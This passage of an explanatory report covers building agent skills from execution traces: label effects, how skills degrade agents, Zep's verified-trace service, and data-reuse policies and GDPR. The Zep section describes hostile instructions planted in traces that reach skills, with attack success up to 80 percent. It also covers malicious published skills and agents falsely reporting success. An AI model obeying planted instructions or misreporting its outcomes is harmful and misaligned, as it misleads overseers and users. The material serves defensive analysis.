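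On support tasks, workflows beat ontologies by an average of 1.7 points (0.3 to 3.1), but this may be because the agent didn't always open the relevant ontology, rather than because of the form itself. The agent saw only each skill's name and description until it opened the file. It had one workflow available, but had to choose among two or three ontologies, one for each group of tasks. In the bank's domain, the agent had opened the successes-only workflow before all 258 of its failures. With ontologies from the same kind of evidence, it had opened the relevant one before only 146 of 267 failures.

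### What the labels were worth

On support tasks, skills from the labelled mix scored 3.1 points higher than skills from the unlabelled mix (1.4 to 4.7), averaged over the two forms. Skills from the labelled mix gained about 3.4 points over no skill, and those from the unlabelled mix only 0.3, so hiding the labels removed nearly all of the benefit. This comparison doesn't depend on the older runs. On professional tasks, the difference was 0.3 points (−0.8 to 1.4), which is compatible with no effect or a small one in either direction.

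The instructions changed along with the labels. The model had to contrast successful and failed runs when it had labels, but without them it had to describe recurring patterns and "not infer which steps caused success". Part of the 3.1-point difference may therefore come from the more cautious instructions, although a team without labels would need similar ones.

Three tasks suggest what the labels contributed. In two hotel tasks, a customer wanted to upgrade three rooms in a group booking. The agent passed all ten runs with the ontologies from the labelled mix, which required one combined charge, and failed all ten with those from the unlabelled mix, which lacked this rule. In the third task, an employee reported a stolen phone without giving an identifier. The skill from the unlabelled mix had a rule to stop in such cases, so the agent never created the ticket and failed all five runs.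 It passed all five with the skill from the labelled mix. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, so the examples illustrate possible explanations but don't test them.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, found a much larger effect on tasks in a computer terminal. When all the source runs had succeeded, hiding the labels made little difference. When three runs had succeeded and two had failed, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74.6 percent of the tasks with a skill from labelled runs, 50.0 percent with no skill, and 40.0 percent with a skill from unlabelled runs.

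Jiang and colleagues may have found a larger effect because they appear to have tested each skill on the same task that supplied its traces. In that case, a label nearly reveals the answer, because it identifies a complete solution to the test. Kang and colleagues tested skills on new tasks, so their smaller figure better indicates how much labels would help with future requests.

Failures are useful mainly alongside successes. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) varied the share of successful runs from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 25. The best share depended on the benchmark, and on one, a mix of mostly failures did best, but skills from failures alone consistently did worst. Failures show an agent what to avoid but still leave it many wrong options. On support tasks, skills from Kang and colleagues' labelled mix of successes and failures beat skills from successes alone by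 2.4 points (0.8 to 4.1). However, the successes came from easier tasks, which the agent could nearly always do already, so the failed runs may not explain the whole gain.

Staff could label fifty traces per skill by hand. Assembling the same mix of traces would be harder, because the researchers needed ten attempts at each task to find those the agent passed only some of the time. A real customer usually asks once, so the shop would have to rerun old requests in a test environment or group similar ones, such as complaints about damaged goods. Its labels would also contain errors, especially if they came from a model. The experiment compared labels from the benchmark's grader with no labels, so it doesn't show how much worse a skill gets when some labels are wrong.

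### Mining from randomly chosen runs

Even the unlabelled mix relied on outcomes, because the researchers had used them to choose the tasks and set the ratio of successes to failures. In an appendix, they instead picked up to ten tasks at random, took five runs of each regardless of the result, and hid the labels. This setup comes closest to the situation of a company that has traces but no outcome labels.

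In the five support domains, no skill mined this way had a clear effect. Both forms had negative estimates for hotel bookings, at −1.5 and −2.7 points. Among the professional domains, workflows added 4.5 points in management consulting (1.9 to 7.2) and ontologies added 2.5 in law (0.6 to 4.6). The researchers don't correct these results for multiple tests. After a correction for all 16 comparisons in the appendix, the consulting gain would probably remain significant and the law gain would not.

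The gain in management consulting is surprising because the agent passed only 28.5 percent of those tasks without a skill, so most of the randomly chosen runs were probably failures. The gain was at least as large as that from workflows that used labels (4.1 points for successes only and 2.5 for the labelled mix). These workflows advised the agent to find the right data source, keep to the stated assumptions, extract exact inputs and check its calculations. A model can recognise such advice as sensible without knowing which runs succeeded, but it can't work out in the same way whether a hotel wants one charge or three.

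### How a skill makes an agent worse

A skill can do harm by turning a rule that holds in some cases into a rule for all of them. If the shop's traces came mostly from damaged goods, the model might write that every refund includes the delivery charge, even one for an unwanted kettle. Similarly, in the car insurance tasks, a skill from the labelled mix required a signed form before the agent could add an excluded driver to a policy. The requirement came from a case in another state, and the agent failed all five runs of a task where the form wasn't required. With the skill from the unlabelled mix, the agent passed four of five.

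In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026), Dong, Gao and colleagues collected 307 cases of harm by comparing runs of the same task with different skills or none. In 125 cases, the agent failed with one skill but succeeded with another or with none. In the other 182, it succeeded but used more than twice the tokens or time of the comparison run. Only 38 of the 125 failures involved a comparison with no skill, so most of them don't show that using the skill was worse than using none.

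Irrelevant skills caused two of the 125 failures. In 86, the skill was on the right topic but led the agent to do part of the task wrongly or leave it out. One agent had to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP and gave a plain ratio, which was 100 times too small. Another followed an example that included settings for document search but not for the choice of model, and left out the model settings the task required.

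In 114 of the 182 slow or expensive runs, the skill led the agent to do needless work, which in 67 of them was repeated testing and checking. The length of the skill's text was the main cause in only 43. Agents tend to treat a checklist as compulsory, even when they have made only a tiny change. The shop could cause the same problem with a skill that made the agent look up the delivery record three times before every refund.

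Dong and colleagues looked for harmful cases, so their counts don't show how common harm is. Tank and Nama (2026) give a better idea of this in *The Regression Tax*. They ran three combinations of model and harness on 486 office tasks, once without skills and once with each of three sets of mined skills. Across all comparisons, the skills turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures. The losses, which they call the regression tax, cancelled 59 percent of the gains.

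Some of these gains and losses would have happened without the skills. If an agent passes a task half the time and the skill has no effect, comparing one run without the skill to one run with it will still show a gain 25 percent of the time and a loss 25 percent of the time. Tank and Nama ran each condition only once, so they can't say how many of the 324 losses were due to chance. Chance affects gains and losses alike, so the net improvement of 229, or about 5 points, is more reliable. But it may be too high, because they mined the skills from runs of the same benchmarks. After correction for multiple tests, only 3 of 18 results were significant, all for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheet tasks.

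They examined 81 losses on questions about US Treasury documents and found that in 59 the agent had followed a skill and used the wrong input. In one, the agent had to find the change in spending on public works between 1934 and 1946. Without a skill, it subtracted 407 from 549 and correctly answered 142. With a skill for navigating the documents, it read 949 instead of 549, did the subtraction correctly, and answered 542.

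In another 14 losses, the agent opened no skill but seemed to have been influenced by the skill descriptions that were always in its instructions. One person assigned these causes by reading the traces, so they are plausible but were not established by a controlled test. If they are right, a skill can do harm even when the agent doesn't open it, and a company can't measure the skill's effect by looking only at the runs that opened it.

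The balance between gains and losses depends on how good the agent already is. If b is the pass rate without a skill, f the share of failures that the skill fixes and d the share of successes that it breaks, then

change in pass rate = (1 − b)f − bd

Tank and Nama's totals imply that the skills fixed about 36 percent of failures and broke about 11 percent of successes. At those rates, a skill would stop helping once the agent passed about 76 percent of tasks without it. If the agent already passed 90 percent, the skill would lower its pass rate by almost 7 points. These estimates are rough, because chance inflates both rates and a better agent may also be harder to mislead.

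Other results fit this pattern. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* found that on 37 coding tasks where the agent already passed at least 90 percent of the tests, skills lowered the average score by 0.5 points and increased token use by 64 percent. On ten tasks of medium difficulty, skills raised the average score by 3.6 points but nearly tripled token use.

*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* reports much larger benefits for 58 skills in production use, with an average gain of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 for accuracy and reaching the goal. The skills' authors help write the tests, so the tests cover the work each skill was meant for. Here too, the benefit shrank as the model improved. A skill that improves results with one model may worsen them with a later one, so a team has to repeat the comparison with and without the skill whenever it changes the model.

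## Zep's service for building skills from verified traces

The outcome labels in Kang and colleagues' experiment came from a benchmark. A company that mines skills from its own agents' work needs another source of labels and must decide which skills its agents may use. Zep, which sells software that gives agents access to company data, launched a service for this in November 2026.

*Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the service, Zep Agent Skills, and reports that its skills raised the pass rates of three weaker models by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. Those models were repeating tasks that a stronger model had already attempted, so the result is only weak evidence that the skills help with new tasks. All the paper's authors work for Zep. *Zep Compiles Agent Runs Into Skills* (2026), a commentary published on the software directory APIs.io, notes that the company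 also chose the benchmarks, but praises the rule that every skill must cite evidence.

### The file an agent loads

Zep delivers its skills in the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic developed for its coding agent. A skill in this format is a folder with a text file called SKILL.md and, if needed, scripts, reference documents or templates. According to API Evangelist, the file must give a name and a description, and may add four other fields, including a licence and a list of allowed tools. The skill's instructions come after these fields.

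An agent sees only each skill's name and description until it opens the skill, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment. If the invented shop had 100 skills, each with 1,000 tokens of instructions and a 40-token description, its agent would start with 4,000 tokens of descriptions instead of 100,000 tokens of instructions.

Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in October 2026. By then more than 70 agent platforms supported it and people had published 1 million skills, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). The standard is very short, and Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called it "quite heavily under-specified". Security guidance for people who write and install skills is still listed as future work.

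The SKILL.md format doesn't cover where a skill came from, whether it worked or who may change it. Zep therefore keeps a fuller record of each skill, including its evidence and history, and generates the SKILL.md file from that record.

### Who confirms that a run succeeded

Suppose the shop uses Zep. Its agent refunds $48 for the cracked kettle and reports success. After the customer objects, a support worker cancels the refund and explains the mistake. The agent then handles the request a second time, refunds $54 and again reports success.

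Zep stores the outcome that the agent reports separately from the verification strength, which is the level of evidence for that outcome:

| Who confirms the outcome | Verification strength | Can a success support a new skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | No |
| The agent itself | Self-reported | No |
| A test or other system that the shop has registered | Independent | Yes |
| A person with permission to verify outcomes | Independent | Yes |

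Zep determines a confirmation's strength from the submitter's identity, so an agent can't promote its own report by calling it a test result. In the refund case, a registered program that compares the payment ledger with the policy would mark the first run as a failure and the second as a success. Without confirmation from that program or an authorised person, Zep would have only two reported successes and couldn't build a skill from either.

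Zep can also import traces and their scores from monitoring platforms such as Braintrust and LangSmith. A person sets the score that counts as success and can register the import as a verifier, which makes the scores count as independent evidence. If a model grader produced those scores, the evidence is only as reliable as the grader. Zep confirms who submitted a result but doesn't check whether the result is true. If two confirmations of the same run conflict, Zep won't automatically admit a skill built from that run.

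A failed run and its retries form what Zep calls an attempt family, which counts as one piece of evidence. Both runs in the example concern the same customer and order, and the agent got the second one right after a person had explained the mistake, so together they count as one confirmation that the procedure works. If every retry counted separately, repeating one refund five times would make the procedure appear five times as well supported. The rule works only if the harness links each retry to the original run.

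### Writing and checking the skill

Once the trace is complete, Zep turns it into a skill in six steps:

1. A model summarises the run and cites the recorded event behind each claim. Ordinary software deletes any claim that it can't match to an event. The summary helps Zep find relevant runs, but only the events count as evidence.
2. Zep assigns the run to a task family, such as refunds for damaged goods, unless the shop has already done so. It sets aside runs that don't clearly fit a family.
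3. A model in a role called the Reflector reads the family's runs and existing skills. It can propose a new skill, an edit, a merger of similar skills or no change, and it can report that new evidence contradicts an existing skill. It cites events for every claim and replaces details such as order number 4417 with placeholders.
4. A scanner, which combines fixed rules with a model, rejects proposals that contain personal details or instructions taken from a tool's output.
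5. A model in a second role, the Curator, checks each claim against the cited events and compares the proposal with existing skills. An unsupported claim blocks only the change that depends on it.
6. Software writes out the finished skill, and another scanner checks it.

The failed $48 refund can support a warning in the skill about forgetting the delivery charge, but the steps in the procedure have to come from the verified success.

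Chalef and colleagues separate writing from checking because checking a claim is a narrower task and the verdicts leave a record for reviewers. Their experiments don't test whether the separation improves the skills. Citations show that something happened in a successful run, but not that it caused the success. If the agent did some needless checks before paying the $54, the Reflector could cite them and the skill would pass them on to other agents.

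### Admission and ranking

The finished skill is a candidate, and agents can't find it until Zep admits it. By default, Zep admits candidates automatically if they pass checks on their evidence, conditions of use and conflicts with other skills. A customer can require human approval instead, for every skill or only for those that use certain tools.

Zep doesn't test a candidate skill before admitting it, because that would require a test environment and access to the customer's tools. The shop can run its own tests and make admission depend on the results. The evaluation case that requires a $54 refund would be an obvious test to use.

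Each admitted change creates a new version that nobody can alter. If a new version works badly, a reviewer can restore an older one, which Zep saves as a new version. Related changes take effect together or not at all, so a reviewer can't approve a new refund skill while overlooking its conflict with an old one.

Zep needs only one attempt family to build a skill, because some procedures run so rarely that a second success might take months. It labels such a skill provisional and limits it to the tools and environments of the original run. The skill becomes corroborated when two or more families support it.

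When an agent looks for a skill, Zep first excludes those that the agent may not read, that don't suit the request or that have an unresolved conflict. It then compares the words of the request with each remaining skill's name, description and conditions of use, and multiplies the text score by a search weight:

w = [k × n / (n + 1) + s] / (k + t)

Here n is the number of attempt families behind the skill, t is the number of later uses with a verified outcome, and s is the number of those that succeeded. The constant k sets how much the original evidence counts compared with later results. The paper doesn't give its value. If k is 4, a new skill with one family starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.8 if all of its first six uses succeed or falls to 0.3 if only one does.

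The service uses a separate, more cautious measure to determine when a skill counts as established, the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval for the skill's success rate. That lower end is only 61 percent after six successes in six attempts, and 84 percent after 20 in 20.

The search weight measures how often agents succeed when they use a skill, so it also depends on how hard the tasks are. A skill that raises success on a difficult task from 20 to 50 percent gets a weight near 0.5, while a useless skill for an easy task could reach 0.9. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled comparison can show a skill's own effect. This bias matters less if the agent searches within one task family. The weight changes only the order of the results, so a skill that keeps failing can still come first if no other skill matches.

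### Five threats and what the controls leave open

An agent treats a skill as instructions, so a bad skill can do more harm than a false fact in the agent's memory. Chalef and colleagues name five threats and describe a control for each. Their experiments measure pass rates and costs, not how often these controls fail.

**Leaked personal details.** A skill could repeat a customer's name, a password or a private web address from a trace. The Reflector's placeholders and the two scanners should prevent this, but both depend partly on models, which can miss such details. A skill could also describe an unusual case so precisely that a colleague recognises the customer without a name.

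**Planted instructions.** Customers and outside websites supply some of the text in a trace, and a hostile instruction in that text could end up in a skill. Zep tells its models to treat traces as data, and the scanners look for instructions that came from tools. Earlier research showed that entries planted in an agent's memory can steer the agent's later actions. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) found that recurring hostile traces can also shape the skills a system learns.

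Agents often obey such instructions once they are in a skill. Chalef and colleagues cite *Skill-Inject* (2026), a benchmark released in February, which found attack success rates of up to 80 percent against leading models. Newer models may resist these attacks better. Some of the benchmark's instructions are legitimate in one setting and harmful in another, so scanning the skill alone can't reliably show whether they are harmful.

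Public collections of skills also show how hard scanning is. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about one in 630. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 in another collection, including 262 from registries that claimed to run security checks. *Context Matters* (2026) found that the share of skills marketplaces report as suspicious ranges from 6 to 46.8 percent. Scanners therefore seem to miss real threats while raising many false alarms. These rates may not apply to Zep's service, which works from a customer's own traces rather than from skills written by strangers.

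Zep requires independent verification because an agent could report success after a failure, or an attacker could try to make a harmful procedure look successful. But verifiers also make mistakes. Suppose a test passes 95 percent of good runs and 10 percent of bad ones. If the agent gets a task right 80 percent of the time, about 3 percent of its verified successes are failures. If it gets the task right only 20 percent of the time, the figure is about 30 percent. Verified successes are therefore least reliable on difficult tasks, where a skill would be most useful, and Zep can build a skill from a single success.

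A correctly labelled success can also produce a bad skill, because the skill may overgeneralise. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes earlier research in which skills built from verified successes did harm outside their original context.

To keep one company's evidence out of skills that another company's agent reads, Zep stores each agent's traces and skills in a separate namespace and builds each skill from only one namespace. A person can copy a skill to another namespace only within the same organisation or application, and the copy has to pass admission there. Zep also withholds the contents of restricted documents from the models that write skills.

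If one agent serves many customers, their traces can share a namespace. A skill built from one customer's case may then guide the agent's work for another, and only the placeholders and scanners keep the first customer's details out of the skill. If someone deletes a trace, every skill that cites it becomes unavailable at once, which helps a company with a legal duty to delete data. Deleting the trace doesn't recall skill files that someone has already exported.

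**Unsafe procedures.** A skill may include instructions to move money, change records or send messages. Zep doesn't carry out skills itself, and the customer can require human approval for any skill that uses a risky tool. The shop would have to turn on this requirement for its refund tool, because Zep admits skills automatically by default. By contrast, Microsoft's similar service in Foundry never attaches a skill to a live agent, so a developer always has to do it, according to Komma, Kim and colleagues in *Learning agent skills from production traces*.

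### What the weaker models gained

To test the service, Chalef and colleagues had a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempt every task in three benchmarks at its highest reasoning effort. Each benchmark's own checker verified the results. Zep built skills from the successful attempts and admitted them automatically. Three weaker models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills, at two or three levels of reasoning effort.

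In τ³-bench, the agent helps customers of a simulated bank. In AppWorld, it writes code to operate nine simulated apps. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, it does office work, such as HR and IT support, under written policies.

| | τ³-bench | AppWorld | EnterpriseOps-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 97 | 147 | 625 |
| Skills built | 31 | 62 | 275 |
| Strong model's pass rate | 57.2% | 97.3% | 52.8% |
| Weaker models without skills | 13.1–46.4% | 68.5–92.7% | 27.7–49.9% |
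| Gain from skills, in points | 5.2–15.5 | 4.5–18.8 | 8.4–11.4 |

Skills helped in all 26 combinations of benchmark, model and effort. After correction for multiple tests, four of the eight gains on τ³-bench and eight of the nine on AppWorld remained significant. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, all nine uncorrected intervals lay above zero. As with Kang and colleagues' results, the intervals don't account for variation in the skills themselves.

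On EnterpriseOps-Gym, DeepSeek with skills passed up to 58.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent for the strong model. This doesn't make DeepSeek the better model, because the strong model attempted each task once and without skills, while DeepSeek had instructions from attempts the checker had already marked as correct.

The weaker models also had a longer prompt and an extra tool when they used skills. These could have affected the results, but they were present on every task, while the gains were concentrated on certain tasks. On τ³-bench, the average gain was 8.6 points, and it depended heavily on how the strong model had done:

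| Strong model's result in four attempts | Tasks | Gain from skills, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all four | 40 | +17.0 | 11.6 to 22.3 |
| Passed one to three | 27 | +5.0 | −0.5 to 10.5 |
| Passed none | 30 | +0.6 | −2.2 to 4.0 |

The 40 tasks in the first row therefore account for about 82 percent of the total gain. This fits the design, because a task the strong model never solved yields no skill of its own. It also suggests that the content of the skills caused most of the improvement.

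The skills include the names of certain tools, which an agent in τ³-bench otherwise has to look up in a knowledge base because they end in numbers it can't guess. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of knowing these names from the benefit of knowing the procedure. In a real bank, knowing the names would still be useful as long as they stayed the same.

For repeated work, the results support using an expensive model once and a cheaper one afterwards. On τ³-bench, skills cut the tokens used per successful run by 7 to 45 percent. On AppWorld, where runs are shorter, token use rose in seven of nine comparisons. Chalef and colleagues attribute this to the list of all 62 skills, which added about 2,300 tokens to every model call. They expect agents in live use to avoid these extra tokens by searching for skills instead of reading a full list. But the three main benchmarks didn't use the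 search system, and the skills were frozen during the tests. The evaluation therefore doesn't show whether agents find the right skill in a large collection or whether ranking skills by later results helps.

### Whether the skills help with new tasks

Chalef and colleagues tested the skills on the same tasks used to build them, which would be leakage if the aim were to measure performance on new tasks. They disclose this and explain that most tasks in τ³-bench and EnterpriseOps-Gym have little in common, so few would teach a procedure that another needs.

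AppWorld is closer to the shop's situation when the next customer reports a cracked kettle, because each scenario has three variants with different details. For 96 tasks, a skill cited the strong model's run on that exact variant, and the weaker models gained between 5.9 and 22.2 points. For 48 others, the skill came from different variants of the scenario, and scores changed by between −1.4 and 2.1 points, apart from a gain of 9.0 in one comparison. The models already passed most AppWorld tasks, which may have left little room for improvement on those 48.

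On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the weaker models gained 2.0 to 5.6 points on the 295 tasks that the strong model had failed. Skills from other tasks, the longer prompt or the extra tool may have helped. In an earlier experiment, Zep built skills from some of the benchmark's tasks and tested them on 152 others. Four combinations of model and effort gained 3.9 to 5.3 points, while the rest showed no clear effect. Kang and colleagues' best average gain on new support tasks was similar.

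The clearest evidence of transfer comes from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Qwen3-8B, a small model, played 204 games, and Zep turned its successes into 22 skills. The same model then played 134 games in rooms that it hadn't seen:

| Worked example in the prompt | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|
| The same task type for every game | 42.8% | 75.4% |
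| The game's own task type | 74.6% | 82.8% |

A worked example of the right type helped about as much as the skills did, though using both worked best. The new games belonged to the same six types as the old ones, so the skills carried over to new rooms, but the experiment didn't test whether they carry over to new kinds of task.

Chalef and colleagues compare these gains with the gain from training Qwen3-8B on its own runs, which raised the model's ALFWorld score from 62.9 to 76.6 percent. Skills raised the score by more than that from the lower starting point and by less from the higher one. The researchers had to rebuild the test software from a description of the other experiment, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

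Tasks that look alike can also need opposite rules. In one AppWorld scenario, one variant asks for songs that the user has both liked and downloaded, and another asks for songs that they have either liked or downloaded. Zep's compiler kept only one of the rules, and the skills lowered the pass rate on that scenario in two comparisons. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, each combination of model and effort did better with skills on 73 to 94 tasks and worse on 14 to 32. A task counted as passed if at least two of three attempts succeeded.

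A company's gain would therefore depend on how often its work repeats. If skills add 17 points on repeated tasks and nothing on others, the overall gain is 8.5 points when half of all requests are repeats and 1.7 points when a tenth are. Komma and colleagues write that in production "the same question rarely comes twice". They report an average gain of 9.2 points on questions the agents had never seen, but this is also a vendor's figure, from Microsoft's internal benchmarks.

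## GitHub's reuse of Copilot data and the rules on consent, privacy and ownership

Zep builds skills from a customer's traces for that customer's own agents, whereas GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, uses traces from some customers to train models for all of them. On 25 March 2026, GitHub announced that it would train on individual users' exchanges with Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. The policy took effect on 24 April.

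A user can consent to the reuse of their own words, but a trace may also contain an employer's code or a stranger's email. Removing names doesn't fully solve this, because a language model with web search can sometimes identify the people in a text.

### What GitHub collects and why

The policy covers the Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ plans. It excludes Copilot Business, Copilot Enterprise and any enterprise-owned repository. It also excludes students and teachers who get the Pro plan for free, according to *Only with opt-out*, a report by the German technology news site heise.

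Besides prompts and replies, the data includes the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the repository's structure, how the user navigates it and any ratings. It also includes the suggestions that users accepted or changed, which is the kind of implicit feedback that Tencent and Cursor train on.

GitHub may train on private code that Copilot reads while someone is working on it, but it doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", where the code is only stored. If a developer at the invented shop used a personal Copilot plan to fix the refund function in a private repository, that function could enter the training data, but files that Copilot never read would not.

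GitHub may share the data with its affiliates, including Microsoft, which may use it to develop their own AI. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), users' opt-outs still apply after the data is shared, and outside model providers don't receive the data for their own training. heise reports that GitHub also filters out passwords, access keys and personal data, and limits which staff can see the rest.

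Users opt out by turning off a setting in their account. GitHub kept the choice of users who had already opted out of data collection for product improvement. Opting out stops only future collection, so users who want older data erased have to ask GitHub separately.

GitHub mainly argues that real-world data makes models better. It had already trained on Microsoft employees' use of Copilot, and reports that acceptance rates then rose in several languages. It published no figures with this claim, and a higher acceptance rate can mean that the model makes fewer suggestions, as with Cursor's Tab. GitHub also says that its approach follows industry practice, which is broadly true but isn't evidence that users want it.

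Heise reports objections about control and payment. The setting applies to a whole account, so a freelancer who is happy to share open-source work but not a client's code must share both or neither. Some users asked for at least a discount, since GitHub sells the models that their data improves.

The policy still appears to be in force. Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review*, from November 2026, describes the same opt-out and adds Max to the plans it covers. GitHub had said in March that the list of products might grow.

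### Anthropic's new terms and OpenAI's exclusions

Anthropic used to have the opposite default. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that the company didn't train on consumers' or businesses' data unless they gave permission, for instance when they rated a reply. In August 2025 it began asking users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to let it train on their chats and coding sessions. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users had until 8 October to decide, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

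This is a stronger form of consent than GitHub's, because GitHub uses data from people who never saw or answered its notice. But in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Wheeler (2025) calls the change a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allow training unless the user disables it.

Users who agree also let Anthropic keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. If they later delete a conversation, Anthropic won't use it for future training.

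Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that if a user refuses training, the company may still use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train models that detect misuse. If a user rates a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, so someone who has refused training could still make a long chat available for it by rating one answer.

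The current privacy policy, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps the training choice and adds details about connected apps, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Under its *Data policies*, Anthropic still doesn't train on business customers' code or prompts unless the customers choose to provide them.

OpenAI also uses ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out, according to James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*. For the replay study, Williams and colleagues applied further exclusions:

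| | GitHub's training data | Anthropic's training data | OpenAI's ChatGPT replay data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Free, Pro and Pro+ users who haven't opted out | Free, Pro and Max users with the training setting on | ChatGPT users who allow the use of their chats |
| Business use left out | Business and Enterprise plans, enterprise-owned repositories | Team and Enterprise plans, API | Enterprise plan, API |
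| Other material left out | Stored private code, issues and discussions | Incognito chats, raw content from connected apps | Temporary Chats, employees' chats, Codex, chats with attached files |

Other companies use the API to build a model into their own products. An agent like the shop's would normally use the API, so the standard terms keep its traces out of the provider's training data.

### Whom the data represents

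All three companies leave most of their business customers' traces out of their tests and training data. This respects those customers' contracts, but it means both mainly reflect individual users.

Suppose a coding agent fails 10 percent of individual users' tasks and 20 percent of businesses' tasks, and businesses send 60 percent of all tasks. Its overall failure rate is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%

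A random sample of individual users' traces would give an estimate of 10 percent. Neither a larger sample nor reweighting would correct this estimate, because the sample contains no business traces.

Employees' traces can fill part of this gap. GitHub trains on Microsoft employees' interactions, and OpenAI used its own employees' Codex runs to test agent replay. Both sets of traces come from work inside a large company, but each reflects one company's tools and habits.

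OpenAI's check on its forecasts can't detect the problem either, because the forecast and the observed rate come from the same kinds of user. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best represent this filtered part of the traffic. Some of the missing chats may matter a good deal, because people might choose a Temporary Chat for a question about their health or a personal crisis, and several of the study's graders looked for unsafe replies to vulnerable users.

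Opt-outs within the included plans are easier to deal with, because the company knows how many users opted out. Suppose 30 percent opt out, everyone sends the same number of tasks, and the agent fails 10 percent of the tasks the company can count. The overall failure rate would be 7 percent if the agent never failed the users who opted out, and 37 percent if it always failed them. The true rate is probably much closer to 10 percent. If opting out depends on something the company can observe for everyone, such as country, it can give more weight to the remaining users from countries where many opted out. But if people opt out because their work is confidential, the remaining users may have no similar tasks to weight.

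The choice of default also affects whose traces are collected. If 10 percent of users would choose to share their traces, 10 percent would choose to refuse, and the rest never open their settings, an opt-in system gets traces from 10 percent of users. They are probably enthusiasts, like the developers who published their sessions in SWE-chat. An opt-out system gets traces from 90 percent, so its data is more representative, but most of the people in it never made a decision. Anthropic requires users to answer, which avoids this problem but interrupts every user.

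### Four parties to one trace

Return to the cracked kettle, and suppose the shop's agent also reads an email from the courier. The email names a neighbour who signed for the parcel and noticed that the box was crushed. Four parties now have an interest in what happens to the trace:

| Party | What the trace contains | Control over reuse |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Their messages and order | Can object or ask for deletion |
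| The shop | Its policy, its records and any corrections by its staff | Decides whether to reuse the trace, within the law and its contracts |
| The neighbour | Their name and what they told the courier | Has similar legal rights to the customer, but probably doesn't know that the trace exists |
| The model's provider | Replies and tool calls written by its model | May restrict reuse through its terms of service |

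GitHub's terms have users license their inputs to GitHub, but developers can't license code that belongs to someone else, such as their employer. GitHub excludes enterprise-owned repositories, which prevents some of these conflicts, but the exclusion doesn't cover a small firm's code in an ordinary private repository. Employers can set their own rules. Washington State University bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on its code unless they have turned off training and obtained written approval, according to WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*.

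People like the neighbour have the least control, because GitHub and Anthropic ask the account holder for permission but nobody asks the people named in an email the agent opens. Anthropic limits the problem by excluding raw content from connected apps, such as files in Google Drive, unless it is copied into the conversation. If the agent read the courier's email through such a connection, the email itself would stay out of the training data. A reply telling the customer which neighbour had signed for the parcel would presumably go in, though, because Anthropic includes the rest of the conversation. Anthropic also includes data collected by Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser and can read pages that contain other people's details.

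Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* encourages users not to process personal data with the company's products. That advice is hard to follow for anyone whose agent answers email or looks up customers' orders.

Model providers have a commercial interest in how their outputs are reused. GitHub doesn't claim ownership of Copilot's outputs, but a customer who owns an output may still not be free to train on it. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both barred customers from using their services to develop competing models. A shop that stores a model's reply as the wrong answer in a test is unlikely to break such a rule. Fine-tuning another model on thousands of those replies is riskier, and whether a small model that only handles refunds counts as a competitor depends on the exact wording of the terms. Zep's customers face less risk when a weaker model reads a skill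 that a stronger one wrote, because no weights change, but they would still need to check their provider's terms.

### Duties under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It covers such data in traces whether or not the person is a customer, so the neighbour also has rights.

Any use of personal data needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. The shop can process the refund because it has a contract with the customer. Training a model needs its own ground, and GitHub relies on "legitimate interest" for users in the UK and the European Economic Area. This ground doesn't require consent, but the company must have a legitimate aim, need the data to achieve it, and check that the person's interests and rights don't outweigh it. Under Article 21, people can object on grounds related to their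 own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. GitHub's opt-out is simpler because users don't have to give a reason.

The second duty is purpose limitation. Under Article 5, companies must collect data for stated purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 6 lists factors for judging compatibility, such as how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data is and how the reuse could affect the person. Testing the shop's refund agent on an old refund complaint is close to the original purpose. Passing the complaint to another company to train a general-purpose model is much further from it and would be harder to justify.

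Article 5 also requires data minimisation, which limits the data to what the purpose requires. The kettle test needs the price, the delivery charge, the damage and the policy. It works just as well with an invented customer and no neighbour, so complying with the rule doesn't weaken the test. Minimisation is harder to reconcile with benchmarks such as Meta's, which use developers' prompts word for word to stay realistic.

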